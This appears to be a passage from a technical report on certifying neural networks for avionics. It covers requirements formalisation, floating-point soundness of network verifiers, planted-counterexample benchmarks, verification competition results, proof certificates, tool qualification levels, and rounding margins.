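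The study instead builds structured arguments for three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. Intent means the defined behaviour is what people want. Correctness means the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything else in the implementation has no unacceptable effect. The method does not prescribe how to support each claim, so a proof about the network could serve as evidence for correctness.

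The study's requirements specify little about the network's behaviour that a verifier could check. They require the network to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline, but set no tolerance. None requires it to estimate the sideways distance, although that is one of its two outputs. The low-level requirement is that the training data include all known variations that can affect the output, except deliberate attacks, but a network trained on such data can still give wrong answers.

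Paul and colleagues encoded the requirements in SADL, a formal language for describing systems, but they stored each requirement as an English sentence with labels for its type and the component it applies to. A program can use the labels to organise evidence, but it cannot check the sentence against the network. Formal notation of this kind does not meet DO-333's first condition, because the English sentence describing what the network must do has no mathematical meaning.

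The test results show how much real variation can matter. The images came from a flight simulator. The table gives the average squared error on test images for two versions of the network.

| Test images | Trained on all conditions | Trained on mornings only |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Night | 15.7 | 103.4 |

Training on all conditions greatly reduces the average error at night, but it is still more than four times as large as in daylight. These averages also could not support a perception contract, which needs the largest error, because an average can be low even when a few errors are very large.

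Paul and colleagues accept that the network may always encounter an ordinary image that it gets wrong, and that the network alone cannot detect the error. Their design therefore has three cameras, each with its own network. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. This would not help if similar networks all made the same mistake at night, because their answers would agree. But engineers could fully formalise the requirement to compare the three answers, once they decide how far apart two answers must be to count as disagreement. The requirement applies to conventional software, so DO-333 could give credit for proving that the software meets it.

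## Soundness of verifiers and the step from proof to flying code

When a verifier reports that a network meets an exact specification, the result is evidence about the aircraft only if the verifier's algorithm is sound, the program implements it correctly, and the result holds for the code on the aircraft as well as for the network's formula. DO-333 requires all three. Its condition on soundness covers the algorithm, tool qualification covers the program, and the condition on object code covers the last step. Papers that introduce a verifier usually argue only that the algorithm is sound.

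### Rounding and the order of additions

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over the real numbers, where a sum is the same in any order. Processors mostly use floating-point numbers. The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits of precision, so just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) it contains only even numbers. A program that adds 1 to 16,777,216 has to round the result, and gets 16,777,216 again. Therefore

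(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0,  but  (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

A hidden unit that adds these three numbers outputs 0 or 1 depending on the order of addition, so the network's output can change too. The network's formula does not fix the order, and software libraries use whichever is fastest on a given processor.

Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, so the errors are normally tiny. Near 41,000 feet, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.004 feet apart, which makes no practical difference to the altitude limiter. But a tiny error can still make a proved statement false. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in their hidden units:

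SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

In real arithmetic, the softsign function x/(1 + |x|) always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. A proof that the function is monotonic therefore holds for the formula but not for the program. If a requirement says that a bearing's estimated life must never rise as wear increases, a drop of this size in one unit of the network could violate it, although nobody would notice the drop in service.

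### Verified networks that fail when they run

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that neural networks can violate verified robustness properties when they run in floating-point arithmetic. They trained image classifiers and used a complete verifier to find images around which it reported the networks to be robust. They then ran the networks on CPUs and GPUs with five standard implementations of the same layer. For each implementation, they found images inside the verified region that the running network put in a different class. The implementations round differently, so each had its own failures.

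Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for cases where the verified property barely held, so their results do not give a failure rate for ordinary inputs. The errors can also be large if someone designs the network to cause them. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks whose real behaviour differed greatly from what a complete verifier reported, because rounding errors hid the difference. They warned that an unsafe system could pass certification this way. A manufacturer that trains its own networks faces little risk from this, but one that buys a network from a supplier can't rely on a verifier's result to rule out a dishonest design.

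In both studies the verifier's own arithmetic was inexact. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not guarantee that a proof holds for the deployed network, because the network still runs in floating point. The deployed version may also use numbers with fewer bits than the version the verifier analysed. Manino and colleagues conclude that these discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs existing verifiers produce.

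Aviation has an advantage here because an approved avionics program runs on a known processor, whereas a network on the internet may run on thousands of kinds of computer. If the developers also fix the order of every addition, the applicant needs a proof about only one way of calculating the network.

### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming mistake. Such mistakes are hard to find with ordinary benchmarks, because if one tool reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, nobody knows whether the property is true. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with networks built so that the answer is known.

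They started with random inputs and chose a point near the edge of the box around each one. They trained a network to give the wrong class at that point and the right class everywhere else in the box, as far as strong search methods could tell. They kept only the points that these searches failed to find, which left 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Each network also came with queries that had no planted counterexample, so developers could not assume that every property was false.

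A sound verifier may find the hidden counterexample or run out of time, but it must not report a proof. Three well-known tools did:

| Verifier | Network type | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Convolutional, with average pooling | Up to 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT | Convolutional, with average pooling | Up to 10 of 10 |
| Marabou (2023 version) | Convolutional, with tanh units | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou (2023 version) | Transformer | 19 of 20 |

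The table covers only the settings in which faults appeared. On the plain ReLU networks without pooling, no tool reported a false proof.

The faults in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. An average-pooling layer averages the numbers in a small window, then shifts the window by a fixed distance, the stride, and repeats. Both tools used a library, auto_LiRPA, that was written as if the stride always equalled the window's width. When it did not, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since corrected the error. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their program used an external solver, but did not find the exact cause.

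Running two verifiers and accepting a proof only when both agree provides independent evidence only if the verifiers don't share reasoning code. If an applicant for certification had chosen α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both could have reported the same false proof because of the library they share.

### Wrong answers in the competitions

The annual verification competition penalises wrong answers heavily. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues published the number of incorrect results for 2025 and 2026. Seven tools took part in both years:

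| Verifier | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 437 | 2 |

These numbers overstate unsoundness because they include violations reported without a valid counterexample. Only a false proof makes a method unsound in DO-333's sense, since wrongly reporting a violation only raises a false alarm. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 incorrect results in 2026 and no accepted counterexamples, so most of its errors were probably missing counterexamples.

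Some of the errors are harder to dismiss. The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with 60 queries. α,β-CROWN answered all 60 and got one wrong, and NeuralSAT got eight wrong. ACT answered all 72 queries about networks given shifted images. It was right about the 64 true properties, but the organisers rejected its answers on seven of the eight false ones.

False proofs can go unnoticed for a long time, as happened with the transformer benchmark. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every query in it, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later traced the proofs to a fault in the use of an external solver. ACT's 200 proofs on this benchmark in 2026 are similarly hard to check, because no other tool proved more than 123 of the properties.

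### Counterexamples close to a boundary

Rounding also makes it hard to decide which answers are wrong. In 2025 the organisers saw counterexamples that violated a property on some hardware but not on others. The competition had allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that violated the property only within a tolerance. This in effect changed the property being checked, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the relaxed one.

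The 2026 rules separate the input from the output. The input must lie inside the specified set exactly, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and compare the output with the property. If the property is y ≤ 1, the possible outcomes are:

| Output in the reference run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 1.00005 | Correct, and counts against any tool that reported a proof |
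| 0.99995 | Full points, but does not count against a reported proof |
| 0.9998 | Incorrect |

The middle row is separate because its output is within 0.0001 of a violation, so a small rounding difference could explain the disagreement. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes results reproducible but does not define a valid counterexample independently of the implementation.

An applicant can replace the organisers' reference program with the program that runs on the aircraft's processor. If a verifier reports a proof and someone finds an input whose output comes within 0.0001 of violating the property, the proof may still be correct. But a rounding error of 0.0001 could make the property false in flight, so the applicant has to show that the real error is smaller.

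### Outward rounding

The usual way to make a verifier's own arithmetic sound is outward rounding. The program stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. In the sum above, 16,777,216 + 1 lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 leaves the range from 0 to 2, which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the rounded answer, 0.

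This protects the deployed network only if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the deployed program. Suppose the verifier subtracts first. Then 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 is exactly 0, and adding 1 gives a range that contains only 1. That bound is correct for the formula, but a program that adds 1 to 16,777,216 before subtracting outputs 0 in single precision.

Error analysis provides a bound that is valid for any order. When a program adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about

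(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|).

For the three numbers in the example, the bound is about 4, and the real error was 1. The formula covers every order of addition, but it gives a looser bound than following the program step by step. It also doesn't cover faster methods that rearrange the multiplications, such as Winograd convolution, which had larger errors than the other implementations in Jia and Rinard's tests.

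Outward rounding makes bounds wider and calculations slower. Fast matrix libraries for graphics processors normally round to the nearest number, so developers must write their own routines or add a safety allowance to each result. Jia and Rinard reported in 2020 that SMT-based verifiers used inexact arithmetic for efficiency, and that exact mixed-integer solvers performed so poorly that no one had applied them to networks. Researchers have since made progress. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a mixed-integer verifier that is sound for floating-point networks, and studies certificates for networks run in floating point.

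A tool can use sound arithmetic and still be useful. PyRAT's developers state that it maintains floating-point soundness, and in the 2026 competition only two tools settled more queries. PyRAT had no incorrect results.

### Verifying the C code directly

Engineers can try to prove the property for the program that computes the network, instead of analysing the formula and allowing for rounding. Software verifiers already analyse C code using the number formats it runs with, so in principle they cover rounding, overflow and memory errors together.

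To test how well this works, Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small C programs, each known to be safe or unsafe, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They then ran eight leading software verifiers on the programs, using the settings the tools' developers had chosen for a 2024 competition. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. Roughly one verdict in five was therefore wrong, which is far too many for certification evidence.

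The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for the C mathematical library, which networks use for functions such as tanh. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, but the results hardly improved. Earlier versions of the tools had done worse. The benchmark joined the main software verification competition in its 2026 edition, which gives developers a reason to improve their tools' results.

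Dividing the work is more promising at present. A network verifier proves the property for the formula, with a margin, and a separate analysis shows that the C code computes the formula to within a stated error. Airbus already divides its proofs this way, using Fluctuat for the rounding errors. The inference code is short and regular, which should help, but each layer's error bound must still account for the errors of all earlier layers.

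### Proof certificates

A verifier is a large program, but its answer can be easy to check if it also produces a proof certificate, which lists the cases into which the verifier divided the problem and the calculation that settles each one. A much smaller program, the checker, then repeats only those calculations.

The two-input network from the explanation of verification methods has the formula

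y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the requirement is y ≤ 1.2. A certificate needs three cases:

| Case | Bound on y | Known facts to combine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit's input is negative | y ≤ ½x₁ + ½x₂ | ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1) and ½ × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 1 |
| Both units' inputs are positive | y = 2x₁ − 1 | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 1 |
| First is positive, second is negative | y = x₁ − x₂ | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (−x₂ ≤ 0) | y ≤ 1 |

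The verifier had to find the right cases and multipliers (½, 2 and 1). The checker has to confirm that the cases leave no gap, that each bound on y follows from the network's weights, and that the multiplied facts add up to the result. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, so the method works for any case with linear constraints.

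Because the checker does so little, it can use exact fractions. If the verifier's rounding produces a multiplier of 1.9999999 instead of 2, the checker obtains a slightly weaker bound, which is still well below 1.2. If an error in the verifier produces multipliers that do not work, the checker rejects the certificate. In neither case does the checker accept a false proof. Engineers can also prove a small checker correct with the tools they use for other critical code. The 2026 paper on Lipschitz-based certification cites one robustness certifier that its developers formally verified.

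The main drawback is the size of the proof, since a hard query may involve millions of cases and the verifier has to record every one. Exact fractions are also slow to compute with and can grow very long. Zhou and colleagues add that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers, so they cannot check most independently developed tools. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates from all competitors as a longer-term goal, so the fastest tools do not yet have to produce them.

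A checker also cannot detect that the verifier was given the wrong problem. Until version 2.0 was released in 2026, the competition's specification language had no well-defined syntax, and each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed subtly in what they accepted. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and strict types, which bring it closer to the exact notation that DO-333 requires. Engineers and the checker can also read the same file in the same way.

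### Which tool qualification level applies

DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. DO-178C determines the level from the assurance level of the software and from three criteria, which describe how an error in the tool could do harm:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could introduce an error.
2. The tool automates a verification task and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its output to justify omitting or reducing some other verification or development task.
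3. The tool could miss an error in the task it automates, and the applicant uses its output for nothing else.

| Assurance level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A neural network verifier does not produce airborne code, so criterion 1 does not apply. If the applicant uses a proof only to show that the trained model is stable, the tool falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5 at every assurance level. If the proof also justifies omitting tests of the object code, it replaces a task other than the one the tool carried out, so criterion 2 applies. The verifier then needs TQL-4 at levels A and B, and TQL-5 at levels C and D. Since the first issue of ED-324 does not cover levels above C, TQL-5 would be enough for any project that uses it, unless the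 authority asks for more.

For TQL-5, the applicant describes what the tool must do in the project and shows, mainly by testing, that it does so in the environment where engineers will use it. Airbus qualified Caveat through such tests. The applicant does not need evidence about how the developers wrote the tool, so even a tool as new as Vibecheck, which had no incorrect results in the 2026 competition, could in principle qualify. TQL-4 also requires evidence from the tool's development, including detailed requirements for the tool and tests against them, which an applicant can rarely produce without the developers' help.

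Tests on representative cases can easily miss the kind of fault that SoundnessBench exposed. The pooling error appeared only in layers with a particular setting, and it produced a false proof only when the property was false. An applicant can reduce this risk by limiting the tool's approved use to a few layer types and testing each type with planted counterexamples. The applicant would have to repeat the tests for every new version of the verifier, and probably whenever the solvers and graphics libraries it depends on change. Qualification does not replace DO-333's requirement to justify that the method is sound, because an unsound method can pass many tests.

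### Qualifying a checker instead

If a checker examines every certificate, the applicant does not rely on unchecked output from the verifier, so the verifier should not need qualification. The checker needs qualification instead, at the level the verifier would have needed. This arrangement is better for research tools, because their developers can keep changing them without affecting the evidence.

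The argument depends on how much the checker examines. It must read the approved network and property files itself, because a certificate about a different network is worthless, and it must confirm that the cases cover the whole input set. It also must not share a library with the verifier, or an error like the one in auto_LiRPA could affect both. Counterexamples do not need a certificate, because engineers can run the network on the input and check the output.

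A qualified checker would establish the second of the three claims, that the program's answer is correct. It would also make the first claim, that the method is sound, easier to justify, because only the checker's few rules would need a soundness argument. A certificate about the network's formula would still not prove that the same property holds for the code running on the aircraft.

### Keeping the property through conversion and compilation

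As Urban and Miné point out, a tool may be sound only for an idealised version of a program, such as one that uses real numbers, and users then have to establish the rest by other means. For a network, the rest consists of several conversions:

| Step | What can change | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Weights and intermediate values lose digits | A proof about the quantised network, or a bound on the difference |
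| Format conversion | Software merges layers or replaces functions with approximations | A comparison of the weights, and a bound on the difference |
| Compilation | The compiler reorders additions or combines a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding | Compiler settings that forbid this, tracing, or a proved compiler |

Quantisation means storing a network's numbers in a shorter format, often as 8-bit integers. This changes the function the network computes, but integer addition is exact and gives the same sum in any order, provided nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend quantised networks as one solution to the floating-point problem. But each rounding operation replaces a continuous function with a step function, which most network verifiers handle less well.

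Format conversion is difficult to analyse because the usual exchange format, ONNX, describes a network's layers but not the details of the calculation. Manino and colleagues note that it lacks the information needed to verify an implementation. Two programs can follow the same ONNX file and produce slightly different outputs. A program that converts the file into C code generates part of the airborne software, so it falls under criterion 1 and would need TQL-3 at level C unless the applicant verifies the code it produces. Verifying the code is likely to be easier than qualifying the converter, because another program can compare every weight in the code with the original, and engineers can review the short loops around the weights.

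For compilation, applicants can use the same methods they use for other software. CompCert, the formally verified compiler that Airbus has adopted, preserves the floating-point operations in the source, including the order of additions. Many other compilers preserve them only if engineers choose the right settings.

### When a margin is enough

It isn't necessary to show that the deployed program calculates exactly the same numbers as the formula. Let f be the network that the verifier analysed and g the program on the aircraft, and suppose that

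|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ E for every input x in X.

To show that the program's output never exceeds c, it is enough to prove that f(x) ≤ c − E for every x in X. The margin E must be at least as large as the numerical error.

The trained altitude limiter has ample margin for rounding errors when it runs in 32-bit floating point. The requirement allows an error of 50 feet, and the proof shows that the formula's error is at most 42 feet, which leaves 8. The program stores two weights inexactly and performs four operations that may round. At altitudes up to 50,000 feet, these six errors total less than 0.02 feet. The property therefore holds for the program, and the engineers do not need to repeat the proof.

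A margin of 8 feet is not enough if the engineers convert the limiter to whole numbers. Suppose they first round the weights to three decimal places and then calculate

h = max(0, 40,975 − x)  and  y = 40,980 − (999 × h) / 1,000,

where the division discards the remainder. With these rounded weights, the separate bounds added up to 59 feet, which is over the limit, but the direct analysis gave at most 46. Discarding the remainder adds less than one foot, so the program's error stays below 47 feet and the requirement holds. The engineers also have to prove that 999 × h fits in the processor's number format. It can reach almost 41 million, which is fine for 32 bits and far too large for 16.

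In a large network, the bound on E can become large enough to be a problem. If a unit adds 1,000 products, each no larger than 1, the worst-case rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1,000 × 2⁻²⁴ × 1,000, or 0.06. Later layers can amplify this error and add their own. Real errors are usually much smaller because many rounding errors cancel out, but a proof cannot rely on this cancellation. Switching to 64-bit numbers reduces the bound by a factor of about 500 million but uses more memory and time.

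A network that chooses between classes or advisories does so by comparing scores. If each score may be wrong by up to E, the winning score must lead by more than 2E to be certain of winning on the aircraft. This condition cannot hold everywhere, because the lead shrinks to zero near the boundary between two advisories, and the program and the formula may disagree there. The requirement has to permit either answer in that narrow region, or the system has to avoid relying on the network there.

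The collision avoidance designs that combine a network with stored table entries can do the latter. In the design that divides the inputs into boxes, engineers can accept a proof for a box only if the lead is more than 2E, and use the table elsewhere. The design that rounds its inputs to a grid doesn't need a bound on E, because engineers can run the compiled program on the aircraft's own processor for every grid point. The advisories they check are then the ones the aircraft will receive.
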